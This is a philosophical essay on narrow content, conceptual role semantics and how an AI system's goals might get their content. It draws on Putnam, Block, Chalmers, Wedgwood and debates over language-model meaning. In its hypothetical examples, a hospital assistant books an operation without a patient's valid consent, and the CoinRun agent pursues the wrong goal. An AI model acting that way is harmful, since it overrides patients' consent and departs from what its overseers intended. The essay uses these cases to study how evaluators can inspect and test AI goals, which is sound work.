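The account gives the same results as the diagonal in all four contexts when we apply it to the English sentence "The tank is full of water". But those results come from what an English speaker would conclude about the word "water", and the reservoir agent has no words and can't consider descriptions.

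### What could replace reflection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar worry about animals, many of which presumably have contentful states but can't reason about hypothetical scenarios. An engineer could reason about such scenarios for the reservoir agent, but she would use her own concept of water. She would count XYZ as a failure for the agent trained on H2O because her word "water" doesn't apply to XYZ.

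She could instead simulate each scenario through the agent's sensors and record when it closes the valves. But this would count too many scenarios as successes. The agent closes the valves when the tank is full of XYZ, whichever liquid it was trained on. It also closes them when the tank is empty and the gauge is stuck at "full". If closing the valves counted as endorsement, the agent could never be wrong about having achieved its goal.

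Chalmers's test allows for error because the person accepts a full description of the scenario, including any faulty gauges. The nearest equivalent for the agent would be to give it all the information it can use. Suppose it can read a second gauge and reopens the valves when the two gauges disagree. The empty tank would then count as a failure. The tank of XYZ would still count as a success, because the agent can't distinguish XYZ from H2O by density, conductivity or clarity. On this version of the test, the agent's goal is for the tanks to be full of anything with the right values for those three properties. These success conditions are definite and duplicates share them, but Putnam's account would give different ones.

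In 1982 Daniel Dennett proposed another method that needs no reflection. He suggested that a subject's narrow content consists, roughly, of the worlds to which the subject is ideally suited, meaning those where its attempts to satisfy its desires always succeed. Critics replied that a baby who jerks its hand away from a hot object is well suited to worlds where heat damages skin, but needn't believe that heat is damaging.

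Dennett's method has a more basic problem as an account of goals, since it assumes we already know what would satisfy the subject. If the CoinRun agent's goal is the coin, the agent is suited to levels with the coin at the far right, but if its goal is to reach the end of the level, the coin's position makes no difference. So we can't use the method to find out which goal the agent has.

The hospital assistant can at least read a description, so an evaluator could describe, without using the word "consent", the case of the woman who signed only an admission form, and then ask whether she has consented to the operation that a surgeon added later. The answer may not come from the state that guides the assistant's bookings, so the evaluator should also put the same facts into the hospital's records and see whether the assistant books the operation.

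Suppose the assistant answers that the woman has not consented but books the operation anyway. People also sometimes act against their considered judgment, and we usually treat that judgment as the better guide to what they want if they change course after thinking about it. The evaluator can look for the same pattern by asking the question and then checking whether the assistant cancels the booking. If the answer never affects the bookings, it shows how the assistant uses a word, not what would achieve its goal.

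Even then the assistant's reflection may not be a priori. It learned the word "consent" and its facts about hospitals from the same text, so it is hard to tell which of its answers depend only on the concept. In his paper on AI systems, Chalmers doesn't limit content to systems that can reflect. He allows that a mouse's map-like representation of places has a content that a set of possible worlds could specify. He instead determines what a state represents by the information it carries and how the system uses it. He notes that few people think either principle is enough alone.

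### Mirror Man

Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's *Précis of narrow content* (2020) summarizes an argument from their 2018 book *Narrow Content* that threatens both repairs. By a "thought" they mean a particular occurrence of any state that a "that" clause can describe, so the argument covers hopes and desires as well as beliefs.

A content assignment pairs every possible thought with a content, which determines a truth value at each index. An index lists whatever the truth value is relative to, which in the simplest case is just a possible world. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne call an assignment narrow if any two thoughts with the same "qualitative agential profile" receive the same content. A thought's profile covers its intrinsic character and its relations to everything else in the agent's inner life, without reference to particular individuals. Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne,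 Narrow Content*, compares this to two duplicate houses, where the brick at the top left of one porch has the same position as its counterpart in the other.

Narrow assignments are easy to construct, since any assignment that gives every thought the same content is narrow. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne therefore require that a thought's content, evaluated at the thought's own index, have the thought's actual truth value.

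If indices contain only worlds, no narrow assignment can meet this condition. Varnsen and his duplicate sit in identical offices in the same world, and each thinks "I am in room 250," but only Varnsen is right. Adding the agent to the index solves that case but not the case of Loop Lady, who travels back and forth between Earth and Twin Earth while her inner life repeats itself exactly. She has matching thoughts at different times, some true and some false, so the index also needs a time. An index then contains a world, an agent and a time, the same elements as a centered world.

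Mirror Man is a problem even for these indices. The left half of his body and brain is an exact mirror image of the right half, but the philosopher Kit Fine is on his left and a perfect wax copy of Fine is on his right. At the same moment, he thinks "That is human" about Fine with one half of his brain (thought l) and about the copy with the other (thought r).

1. Because Mirror Man is symmetrical, l and r have the same qualitative agential profile.
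2. A narrow assignment must therefore give them the same content, f.
3. Both thoughts occur in the same world, in the same agent and at the same time, so they have the same index, i.
4. Since l is true and r is false, f(i) would have to be both true and false.

Someone could add the thought's location to the index, but Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne respond with further cases that raise the same problem. A more radical option, which they call thought-relativism, puts the thought itself in the index. This blocks every counterexample of this kind, but it makes the condition about truth values too easy to meet, because every thought could have the same content and the index would account for all differences in truth. A thermostat's goal and the hospital assistant's goal could both have the content *this goal is achieved*, and nobody could learn anything about either system from that.

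### Replies to Mirror Man

Chalmers, reviewing *Narrow Content*, agrees that Mirror Man refutes accounts whose indices contain only a world, an agent and a time. He had already drawn that conclusion from a case by David Austin, in which someone sees two identical red dots through two tubes and thinks "That is red" about each. He responded by adding particular experiences or thoughts to the center of a scenario.

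Chalmers denies that Mirror Man shows that content depends on anything outside the thinker. A symmetrical thinker in a symmetrical galaxy could think of each of two people, in matching thoughts, that they are being observed, when someone outside the galaxy is observing only one of them. By the same reasoning, the content of these thoughts would depend on something beyond the galaxy, which isn't plausible. Chalmers concludes that content depends on particular things, and not only on their qualities, but those things might all be inside the thinker. Mirror Man's two thoughts might be that the cause of *this* experience is human and that the cause of *that* experience is human, where the experiences are exactly alike but distinct.

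Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne call such content quasi-narrow. It depends only on what is inside the thinker, but duplicates don't share it because each has their own experiences. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne suspect that requiring content to be only quasi-narrow rules out too little to be of theoretical interest. Chalmers replies that the view is "internalist enough to be interesting", because the content of the thoughts doesn't depend on external objects or the linguistic community.

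Chalmers seems to be right for the purpose of inspecting an AI system. An engineer can identify a particular component as easily as she can describe it. She does lose the guarantee that two copies have goals with the same content, but she can still state a rule that covers both.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anandi Hattiangadi answers the argument by treating Mirror Man's two hemispheres as two agents, so the two thoughts have different indices. Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, similarly asks what makes Mirror Man one person rather than a pair of conjoined twins. He also questions whether a particular thought has a location in the brain. The reply is plausible for Mirror Man, but Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have other examples that it doesn't cover.

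Byrne thinks that beliefs are states of whole agents, and that there is no good reason to suppose that separate thoughts occur inside them. He argues that this makes things worse for defenders of narrow content, because without individual thoughts they can't avoid counterexamples by adding thoughts to the index, and he thinks Mirror Man remains a counterexample. In *Reply to Byrne*, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2021) defend their focus on thoughts as better suited to what internalists usually want. They also describe one way of assigning contents to whole agents, and concede that Mirror Man would not threaten it.

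Speaks (2020), in *Galacticism, thought-relativism, quasi-internalism*, explores how someone might develop the two views that escape the argument. According to the encyclopedia, he concludes that thought-relativism will "collapse into quasi-internalism" if it is to give the right results about a priori knowledge. If so, thought-relativism is not a separate way of saving narrow content, and its defenders are left with content that duplicates don't share.

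Sawyer (2020), in *The nature of content*, objects that many of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's examples involve indexical thoughts, which are expressed with words such as "I" and "that", and that these examples therefore have no bearing on whether other thoughts are narrow. Even if she is right, her objection would do little to defend narrow content for control systems, whose goals often concern *this* tank or *this* valve.

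### Duplicated components in one network

A machine can raise the same problem as the imagined symmetrical person. Suppose a reservoir agent consists of two copies of one module. Each copy has the goal that *this tank* be full of water, but one controls the north tank and the other controls the south tank. The two copies have received identical readings since installation. Today both gauges read "full", but the south gauge is stuck and the south tank is a quarter empty.

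The two goal states have the same internal profile and belong to the same agent, in the same world and at the same time, but only one of the goals has been achieved. A narrow content whose only parameters are world, agent and time therefore can't give the right answer for both.

Treating the modules as two agents works well if they operate independently. It is less convincing if they share a planner that weighs the two tanks against each other and decides which to fill first, since the system then acts more like one agent with two goals.

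Exact symmetry is probably rare in trained networks. Engineers usually start training from random weights, partly so that units don't all learn the same thing. A language model applies the same weights at every position in a text, but it also receives information about position, so if the hospital assistant reads identical records for two patients, it can still distinguish them by their order.

Small asymmetries don't fully solve the problem. If the shared planner always checks the north module first, the two goal states have different profiles, and a narrow assignment may give them different contents. But the order of checking doesn't explain why one goal concerns the north tank and the other the south. If someone swapped the cables, each module would control the other tank, and the planner would still check the modules in the same order.

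Quasi-narrow content handles this case better. On this account, each module's goal is for the tank connected to it to be full. An engineer could learn this from the network, but she would need the wiring diagram to know which tank each goal concerns, and she would have to measure the south tank to learn that it is a quarter empty.

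## Conceptual role as the content of a representation

An engineer who opens one of the duplicated modules finds only numbers, none labeled "full tank" or anything similar. If she decides that a certain state represents a full tank, she will do so because of what the state does. A gauge reading of "full" switches it on, and it then closes the valve.

Conceptual role semantics turns this sort of reasoning into a theory of content. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, its many versions all locate an item's content in its use, rather than in what it is made of or what accompanies it. Ludwig Wittgenstein and others had suggested that a word's meaning is its use among speakers. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, explains that the theory adds a symbol's uses inside a brain or a computer. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for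 Psychology*, set out a version designed to give narrow content. Loar also drew on conceptual role semantics in his 1988 account of psychological content.

### Which causes and effects count

Every internal state has effects that are irrelevant to its content. For instance, the full-tank state may warm the chip slightly when it switches on. In Block's analogy, herring eat things and flee from things, but their culinary role includes only the causes and effects that have to do with human dining. Similarly, a representation's conceptual role includes only the causal relations that matter to inference, decision making and the like, and that help to connect sensory input with behavior. A word's conceptual role is its contribution to the roles of sentences.

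A state's conceptual role also includes what the state would do in other circumstances. A hospital assistant may be disposed to respond in a particular way if a patient withdraws consent halfway through a procedure, even if it has never encountered such a patient, and that disposition can be part of the role.

A representation has a role only within a system. Block imagines two machines that read the string CDAOTG. One reads the odd-numbered letters and gets CAT, while the other reads the even-numbered letters and gets DOG. Nobody could tell what the string represents from the string alone, and the same is true of a pattern of activity in a network.

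Some differences in reasoning, such as how long someone takes to draw a conclusion, clearly don't change what they mean. It is much less clear whether two people have different concepts if one infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and the other doesn't. Block says the crucial question for his theory is when two roles are the same, and he doesn't claim to have answered it.

### A symbol that means "and"

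Logical words are the theory's best examples. Chalmers, in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, gives the role that makes a mental symbol AND stand for conjunction:

1. Accepting P and accepting Q together lead to accepting P AND Q.
2. Accepting P AND Q leads to accepting P.
3. Accepting P AND Q leads to accepting Q.

The symbol's shape is irrelevant. If a thinker used a squiggle in these three ways, it would mean "and". If accepting P alone were enough for accepting P-squiggle-Q, and accepting P-squiggle-Q no longer led to accepting P or to accepting Q, the squiggle's role would be closer to that of "or".

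Block's example is the conditional "if Felix is a cat, then Felix is an animal". Someone who has this sentence in mind and comes to believe that Felix is a cat will tend to conclude that he is an animal. If they learn instead that Felix is not an animal, they will tend to conclude that he isn't a cat. And if they wonder whether Felix is an animal, they will tend to look for information that he is a cat. So a role can include what a thinker looks for as well as what the thinker concludes.

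### A harder case: water

A short list of inferences would not be enough to specify the content of "water". Oscar expects water to quench his thirst, fall as rain and put out fires, but he could give up any one of these expectations and still have the concept. He also can't define the word using only words he understood before he learned it.

Block thinks that people acquire many concepts, such as force, by learning to use a whole group of terms together. When he first studied physics, he met "energy", "momentum", "acceleration" and "mass" all at once, and never learned definitions of them in everyday terms. He learned how the new words related to each other and to some old ones, and above all how to get the right numbers when he solved problems.

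The role of "water" helps to explain behavior on both planets. Block imagines that he and his twin are each standing beside a swimming pool when they notice that their pants are on fire. Each thinks that water puts out fires, and each jumps in. One lands in H2O and the other in XYZ, but both reasoned about "water" in the same way.

The role doesn't determine which liquid either man is thinking about, but Block claims only that it determines how the reference gets fixed. His example is the name "Moses". Suppose historians found that the man behind the biblical stories was an Egyptian fig merchant who had made them all up. Most of us would conclude that Moses never did those things, rather than that Moses never existed. Block takes this to be a fact about the role of names in our thinking, and he thinks it shows that a name refers to the person at the start of the right causal chain, even if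 that person doesn't fit the stories.

This helps determine whether Putnam's account of "water" applies to the reservoir agent, which Fodor's function left open. Unlike Oscar, the agent is not disposed to reserve its representation for one kind of liquid. If Block is right, this internal fact is a reason to think that its goal concerns anything that produces the right readings.

### Roles that stop at the boundary

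Block's conceptual roles, which he calls "short-armed", begin with stimulation of the sense organs, or with the signals those organs send inward, and end with bodily movements or the signals that produce them. Gilbert Harman's roles are "long-armed" because they extend to things in the world. Harman calls his version "nonsolipsistic" for the same reason, in a passage reprinted in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*. For him, a concept is the concept of red partly because it is involved in the perception of red objects.

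Only short-armed roles give narrow content. The two reservoir agents are duplicates, so they share every short-armed role. Their long-armed roles differ because one agent's states are connected with H2O and the other's with XYZ.

Block uses a thought experiment to explain why he wants conceptual roles that duplicates share. He imagines a tour bus carrying people from Earth and Twin Earth who have no relevant differences in their genes or in the stimulation their bodies have ever received. If a psychologist classifies their attitudes broadly, the Earth passengers prefer water to gasoline and the Twin Earth passengers have no attitudes to water. The psychologist would then have to attribute much of the variation among the passengers to something that never affected any of their proteins or synapses.

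Long-armed roles also pose a problem when a thinker moves to a new environment. A traveler from Earth lands in a sea of XYZ and radios home that he is "surrounded by water". His perceptions and actions now connect the word with XYZ, so Harman's theory seems to make the message true. Harman agrees with Putnam that it is false, so he defines the role by what the traveler normally uses the word for. He also includes the role that "elm" plays in the minds of experts, to explain how Putnam can refer to elms without being able to recognize one.

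Block argues that Harman's conceptual roles, which extend into the world, already include a theory of reference. Block's own roles are "short-armed", meaning they stop at the skin. If we remove the external part of Harman's roles, we are left with Block's, so their dispute may be merely verbal. The distinction still matters to people who inspect machines, because an engineer can study the short-armed part of a role using a network's weights and code, but has to examine the system's environment to study the rest.

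### When a disposition is a mistake

People are disposed to make errors. Someone who sometimes mistakes a coyote for a dog is disposed to apply "dog" to coyotes, but "dog" doesn't mean *dog or coyote*. A disposition to infer is only a tendency, whereas a rule also determines which inferences are correct.

Saul Kripke illustrated the problem with arithmetic. In Block's version, one person means addition by "+" and mistakenly says that 57 + 65 is 5. Another means a function that gives 5 for those two numbers but otherwise matches addition, and so is right to say 5. We can't tell from what they say which function each person means.

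One reply is that the first person would correct the answer after checking it. Critics respond that two people could share even their dispositions to correct themselves and still mean different functions. Another reply is to idealize. Physicists state the law of free fall for a world without friction, and perhaps a theory of content can describe roles in the absence of error. In 1986 Block left open how far to take this. Hartry Field had proposed that two sentences A and B have the same conceptual role if and only if

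P(A | C) = P(B | C) for every other sentence C,

where P(A | C) is how confident the thinker would be in A given C. But Harman calculated that a thinker with only thirty pieces of possible evidence would need about a billion such probabilities, which no real person could keep track of. If the theory stays close to how people really reason, on the other hand, roles may have to include the gambler's fallacy.

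The problem with the hospital assistant is whether its readiness to accept an admission form as consent belongs to the role of its consent concept. If every disposition counts, the assistant has a different concept that a form does satisfy, so it isn't misapplying the concept of consent. An evaluator would then need another standard to call the bookings mistakes. She could use what the designers intended or what the training rewarded, but both are outside the network, so the resulting content would no longer be narrow.

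The assistant's own corrections, such as canceling a booking after reading the consent policy, would be an internal standard. This standard doesn't answer Kripke's objection, and it works only for systems that correct themselves.

### Whether meaning explains inference

We usually explain inferences by citing meanings. For example, someone who believes that it is cold and wet will also believe that it is wet, because she understands "and". But if understanding "and" is just being disposed to make such inferences, we seem to be saying only that she makes this inference because she tends to make inferences like it.

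The reply has two parts. First, a theorist must describe roles without mentioning meanings. Block insists on this because the account would otherwise assume what it is meant to explain, though he admits that the task is daunting. Second, a disposition can explain its instances, although the explanation is rather thin. If a glass broke because it was fragile, we can infer that breaking it took little force and that a similar glass would probably break if dropped. Similarly, if one inference comes from a general disposition involving "and", we can expect many others.

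Learning provides a stronger argument for starting with roles. Fodor once reasoned that to learn a word, we must form a hypothesis about its definition in terms we already have. Since few words have such definitions, he concluded that most of our concepts must be innate. Block avoids this conclusion by arguing that learners don't need definitions, because they can acquire a concept by coming to use a word in the right way.

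The point is even more persuasive for neural networks, which usually begin training with random weights. It is hard to see what a state in such a network could mean before training gives it a role. Any meaning it has later presumably came with the dispositions it acquired in training, or with the connections to the world that the training data supplied.

### Whether a role is content at all

Fodor accused Block of a "fallacy of subtraction", the assumption that if we remove a word's relation to the world and to other speakers from its meaning, what remains is still a kind of meaning. Block agrees that subtraction can fail, since there is no such thing as colorless redness. But he needs only to claim that conceptual role helps to determine meaning. He compares narrow content to the movement of a fist when one person hits another, which isn't a hit by itself but is necessary for one.

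Fodor also objected that conceptual roles connect words only to other words. He imagined someone who claims that "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" means "Find out whether a certain sentence occurs in a certain book in the New York Public Library." On that reading, the question wouldn't be about Napoleon. Block replies that conceptual role isn't meant to specify what a sentence is about, because his theory leaves that to a second, external factor.

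These replies work better for beliefs than for goals, because a short-armed role doesn't by itself supply the outcome that a goal aims at.

John Searle's Chinese room raises a different doubt. A man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols, and his answers are as sensible as a native speaker's. Searle concludes that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. Conceptual role theorists can reply that the man is only one component, and that the whole system understands Chinese. But they are then assuming that the right organization is enough for understanding, which is what Searle denies.

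Block claimed less for his theory than others have since. He was willing to accept a theory that explained only human meaning, and his version requires thoughts to have parts that recombine like words in sentences. Applying his theory to a language model therefore takes further argument.

### The dispute over language models

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn meanings. They imagined an octopus that eavesdrops on two people's messages until it can use their words as they do. If it suddenly had to pick out a coconut, its skill with the word "coconut" would be no help. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply with an argument that has three main premises:

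1. Reference is not what determines meaning in general.
2. Meaning comes mainly from conceptual role, which consists of relations among internal states.
3. A network can recover some of these relations from text, because human conceptual roles produced the text.

They support the first premise with phrases such as "aphid-sized accordion", which we understand although no such thing exists. We could also recognize a postage stamp made of glass, or one too small to see, because we know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery. For the third premise, they point out that people can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, because gravity caused them. They also mention AlphaFold, a network that predicts protein shapes. It often arranges a protein correctly around a zinc ion, although it has never been shown one.

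Piantadosi and Hill conclude that language models probably have some of what gives human concepts their meaning. They count reference as an optional part of a concept's role, which makes their complete roles more like Harman's than Block's. Most of what a model could learn from text alone would be the short-armed part of these roles.

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy also believe that meaning depends on what is inside a speaker, but they reach a much less favorable conclusion about models. They respond to Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, who argue that when a model produces the name "Peano", it refers to the mathematician, because the name's history of use leads back to him through the training text. Baggio and Murphy object that such histories explain reference only for names and a few other kinds of word. "Democracy" doesn't lead back to any object,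 and it is unclear what place "here" could pick out in a model's output.

More generally, they assume that a speaker's mental states determine how words refer, even if the world helps to determine what they refer to. They add that people, rather than words themselves, refer to things. Since they think that language models lack the necessary intentions and cognitive systems, they conclude that neither the models nor their words refer. They suggest that a model's summary of a physics paper can still be about electrons, which would let us check whether the summary is true.

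Baggio and Murphy therefore disagree with Piantadosi and Hill about which internal facts matter. Piantadosi and Hill look for the right relations among a model's states. Baggio and Murphy also require links to systems for thought and planning, and a speaker with intentions and a place in the physical and social world. One could accept that all content is narrow and still agree with either pair.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue from two premises: an output has literal meaning only if its producer has certain intentions, and language models can't have those intentions. The intentions needn't be conscious or easy to put into words. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", the concept that led her to speak determines whether she has said something about an animal or about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye find nothing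 in a language model that could determine meaning in this way. Models split text into fragments that often aren't meaningful units, "bat" receives the same numerical code in either sense, and models learn only to predict the next fragment.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue against conceptual role semantics. They grant that a model's use of "and" fits the three rules for conjunction, but reply that an electronic AND gate has the same structure, and that its two states could stand for on and off, bright and dim, or high and low voltage. The rules make "and" mean conjunction only if what goes on either side of it already expresses a proposition, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think they have shown that nothing in a model's output does.

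A structure as small as the gate can be interpreted in more than one way. If we swap the labels 1 and 0 in its table, the same gate computes "or" instead of "and". But a conceptual role normally includes much more than such a table. In the hospital assistant, accepting "the patient has agreed" leads to a booking and rejecting it doesn't, so an engineer couldn't swap acceptance and rejection without misdescribing the system. This larger role narrows the range of reasonable interpretations, though perhaps not to one.

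The argument about fragments is weaker. Block describes a computer that accepts "3 + 4" and displays "7" but calculates in binary. If we ignore the translation steps, the decimal and binary symbols have the same computational role. A model's fragments may likewise be only a way of getting words in and out. Although both meanings of "bat" start with the same code, later layers of the network combine it with information about the surrounding words, so the activity can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. Sita's sentence would remain ambiguous without such context.

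Hattiangadi and Schoubye rely heavily on evidence about how models encode text and how engineers train them, but Piantadosi and Hill deny that anyone can infer a model's meanings from its architecture, training data or objective, because these may not show how its internal states are related. Piantadosi and Hill seem to be right about this, since we can't tell which internal states a network will develop just from knowing that it is trained to predict words.

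Hattiangadi and Schoubye have another argument that is closer to the Twin Earth cases. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same syntax as English but a very different interpretation. A model trained on English* text with the same statistics as English text would learn the same weights and produce the same outputs. They conclude that a model isn't sensitive to what its training text means. A defender of narrow content would expect the two models to be identical, and could say that they share conceptual roles and differ only in what their words refer to. The defender might also doubt that people could use words in all the same patterns and mean something very different by them.

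Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about outputs, the internal states that control a system's actions might still have content. The hospital assistant's bookings depend on some state that distinguishes records with consent from records without it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view about goals is that if a language model has any implicit intentions, it intends to predict the missing fragment of text. That is a claim about what steers the system, and inspecting the system might show that it is wrong.

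### Looking for roles inside a model

Much of the evidence that Piantadosi and Hill cite concerns resemblance. Researchers have found that models trained on text arrange color words in a way that reflects key features of human color space. Others have translated between two languages by matching the arrangements of their words, without telling the system which words correspond.

These findings suggest that text contains a surprising amount of information about how concepts are related. They are weaker evidence of conceptual roles, because a representation's role consists of its causes and effects. A network could contain an accurate map of the colors that never affected anything the network did, in which case the map would have no role in its reasoning.

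To find an internal state's role, researchers have to change the state and see what else changes. Mini and colleagues did this by replacing the activity of eleven channels in the maze agent and observing its moves. Conceptual role semantics requires a wider range of tests because a concept's role includes its effects on many inferences and decisions.

An engineer could find activity in the hospital assistant that differs between patients who have agreed to a procedure and patients who haven't, then copy it from a case with consent into one without, leaving the written record unchanged. If that activity has something like the role of a concept of consent, the assistant should book the procedure, draft the orders and answer that the patient has agreed. If only the answer changes, she probably hasn't found the activity that guides its bookings.

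Even a clear result would cover only a few of the dispositions that make up the role. The copied activity might also combine with the rest of the network in a way that never happens in ordinary use, which would make its effects a poor guide to the state's usual role. And if every test patient who agreed to a procedure also signed a form for it, the results would fit the concepts of consent and of a signature on file equally well. To distinguish the two, the engineer would have to include patients who signed without agreeing and patients who agreed without signing.

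## How a role in motivation and practical inference could give a goal its content

Suppose the engineer does find activity in the hospital assistant that differs between patients who agreed and patients who only signed a form, and that copying this activity from one case to another changes the bookings. She still can't tell whether she has found a goal. The activity may represent that this patient has agreed, which would make it more like a belief, and the goal of acting only with consent may lie elsewhere in the network.

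A theory of goals therefore has to explain what makes a state a goal rather than a belief, and what makes it a goal to achieve one thing rather than another. The first question has a fairly widely accepted answer, but that answer helps little with the second.

### Goals and beliefs about means

In 1974 David Lewis imagined an interpreter who has to work out what a man named Karl believes, desires and means. She starts out knowing everything about Karl as a physical system and nothing else. Donald Davidson had set a similar problem a year earlier, but his interpreter could use only behavior. Chalmers thinks that AI makes Lewis's version a practical task, because engineers can know almost everything about the algorithm a network runs.

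Lewis held that commonsense psychology defines belief and desire together, by how they interact with each other, with perception and with action. Loar developed a detailed theory of this kind in *Mind and Meaning* (1981), several years before he distinguished psychological from social content. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker's short version, which says that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something, on this version, is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true.

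Belief and desire are each defined partly in terms of the other, but Lewis had a method for defining several terms at once. The theorist says there are two kinds of state that relate to each other, and to inputs and outputs, in the ways the theory describes. Anything with two such kinds of state has beliefs and desires, whether it is made of neurons or silicon.

Suppose the reservoir agent can fill its tank by opening a valve or by starting a pump. One internal state leads it to open the valve when a second state registers that the valve works, and to start the pump when the second registers that the valve has jammed. The first state behaves like a goal, because its effects depend on which means are available. The second behaves like a belief, because the same information would be useful to an agent with different goals. Goals and beliefs should also respond differently to evidence. If the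 gauge reads "empty", a belief that the tank is full should disappear, but the goal of having it full should not.

Goals also produce further goals. In an imaginary record of a chess program's states, Chalmers lists the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. If an engineer lowered the probability to 0.1, the goal of making the move should disappear and the goal of winning should remain.

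These roles are easy to see in some AI systems because programmers built them in. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss the inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town. For each character, a program stores observations, plans and goals as English sentences and passes the relevant ones to a language model, whose output determines what the character does next. One character, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that the best candidate for a desire in such a system is a stored sentence that begins "You desire that".

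The program's stored sentence about a party is a goal because of what the program does with it, but the program would process a sentence about a funeral in the same way. The stored sentence is about a party because its words are English and the language model uses them much as English speakers do. The goal's content therefore comes from something other than the role that makes it a goal.

A few philosophers think desire requires more than a role in motivation and practical inference. On the hedonic theory, an agent desires something only if it is disposed to feel pleasure when that thing seems to be the case, so a system without experiences would have no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could act purely from duty, without any pleasure. A goal state does not require a mind, so the role is enough for it.

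### Two planners and the word "good"

Ralph Wedgwood has argued since 2001 that a role in practical reasoning determines the content of normative concepts, such as the ones we express with "ought" and "good" when we deliberate or give advice.

Wedgwood's account of "ought" resembles the account of "and" as a symbol governed by three inferences. "And" stands for conjunction because conjunction makes those inferences valid. The corresponding rule for "ought" is that someone who judges that she ought to do something is committed to planning to do it. "Ought" stands for whatever makes such plans correct. The book review *Ralph Wedgwood* explains that a term's conceptual role then determines what the term contributes to the truth conditions of sentences.

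If this works, it gives defenders of narrow content something they otherwise lack, which is a goal whose success conditions all duplicates share. The goal of doing what one ought to do would meet this description because duplicates share the role, and the role fixes a reference independently of the local environment.

Much of the support for this kind of view comes from a moral version of Twin Earth that Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons invented in the early 1990s. Its people use "right" to guide decisions and to praise each other, and feel guilty when they do what they call "wrong". But a different property causes them to apply the word than causes us to. Perhaps theirs has to do with duties and ours with consequences. On a causal theory of reference, the two words then mean different things, and a visitor from Earth who says an act is right doesn't contradict a local who says it isn't. Horgan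 and Timmons think the two clearly disagree. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* describes the thesis many draw from this, called referential stability, that any two concepts with the same practical role must denote the same property.

The same paper extends the argument to a single person, Simon, who moves between the two planets. A causal theory would seem to give Simon two concepts of what he ought to do, although he uses both in the same way and can't tell that there are two.

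Wedgwood was writing about rational thinkers, and his account has odd results when applied to machines. Two systems that schedule operations for a hospital could each give every possible schedule a score labeled "good", adopt the schedule with the highest score, and drop it if one with a higher score turns up. One gives high scores to schedules that help patients recover quickly, and the other to schedules that bring in the most money. If the practical role of "good" fixes its content, both systems are aiming at what is good, and they disagree about what that is. On a causal theory, they have different concepts, and neither has to be mistaken.

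The first description would do little to reassure the hospital. It assigns the same goal to two systems that will treat patients very differently, because the role doesn't limit which schedules can get a high score. The more specific contents, recovery and revenue, are much more useful for predicting what the systems will do.

The description would matter, though, if arguments could correct the second system's mistake. A person who thinks the profitable schedule is good may change her mind when she hears that it leaves patients in pain. If such information changes the system's scores only through its effect on revenue, there seems to be little reason to read "good" as more than a label on a number. A chess program also picks the move with the highest score, and few people would say it judges what it ought to do.

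The account is also controversial when applied to people. Wedgwood holds that a rational person who judges that she ought to do something will intend to do it, and he expects a theory of meaning to explain why. *The Nature of Normativity*, a review of his book of the same name, finds this demand hard to understand, since the connection might follow from the nature of rationality or intention instead. Other philosophers accept that moral concepts get their content from narrow roles that include motivation, but doubt that these concepts refer to robust properties.

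Even if Wedgwood is right about "good", his account doesn't extend to most goals. The concept of a full tank, for example, has no special connection with planning, because an agent can aim at a full tank, try to avoid one, or merely notice that it has one.

### Success semantics

Another theory, success semantics, explains content in terms of the connection between belief, desire and successful action. Frank Ramsey sketched the idea in the 1920s, and J. T. Whyte developed it under that name in the 1990s.

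Whyte starts with belief, and holds that a belief is true in whatever circumstances would guarantee that the actions it causes fulfill the desires that combined with it. Suppose a driver believes that a bridge is closed. If she wants to cross the river quickly, she takes a detour, and if she wants a photograph of an empty bridge, she drives to it with her camera. Both actions get her what she wants if the bridge is closed, so her belief represents the bridge as closed.

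This takes for granted what would fulfill her desires. To avoid going in a circle, Whyte gives a separate account of some basic desires. Roughly, the content of such a desire is the outcome that would end it and would also encourage the agent to act in the same way the next time it has the desire. The second condition is necessary because many things can end a desire without fulfilling it. In an example from *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions*, a glass of sour milk can end someone's desire for food, but it doesn't encourage them to drink sour milk again when they are next hungry.

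Whyte saw that this wasn't quite right. If someone secretly drops cherries into your bag, you have the cherries you wanted, but getting them doesn't reinforce anything you did. And if you want real cherries, a good enough imitation will satisfy you and reinforce what you did. Whyte therefore counted only outcomes that would still have these effects however much your perception improved. Anandi Hattiangadi objected that we can't say what counts as an improvement without assuming what you want.

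The remedy is no easier to apply to the reservoir agent. With a spectrometer it could distinguish XYZ from H2O, but its present weights don't determine whether it would then refuse to fill the tanks with XYZ. That would depend on how engineers trained it to use the new readings.

The CoinRun agent is a problem for Whyte's theory, even though reinforcement learning looks like a natural place to apply it, since it strengthens whatever behavior led to reward. Only the coin reinforced the agent's behavior during training, so on Whyte's principle the agent should have wanted the coin, yet it ran past the coin. After training, the agent's weights stayed fixed and no outcome reinforced anything. The theory seems better suited to animals, which keep learning from what they get.

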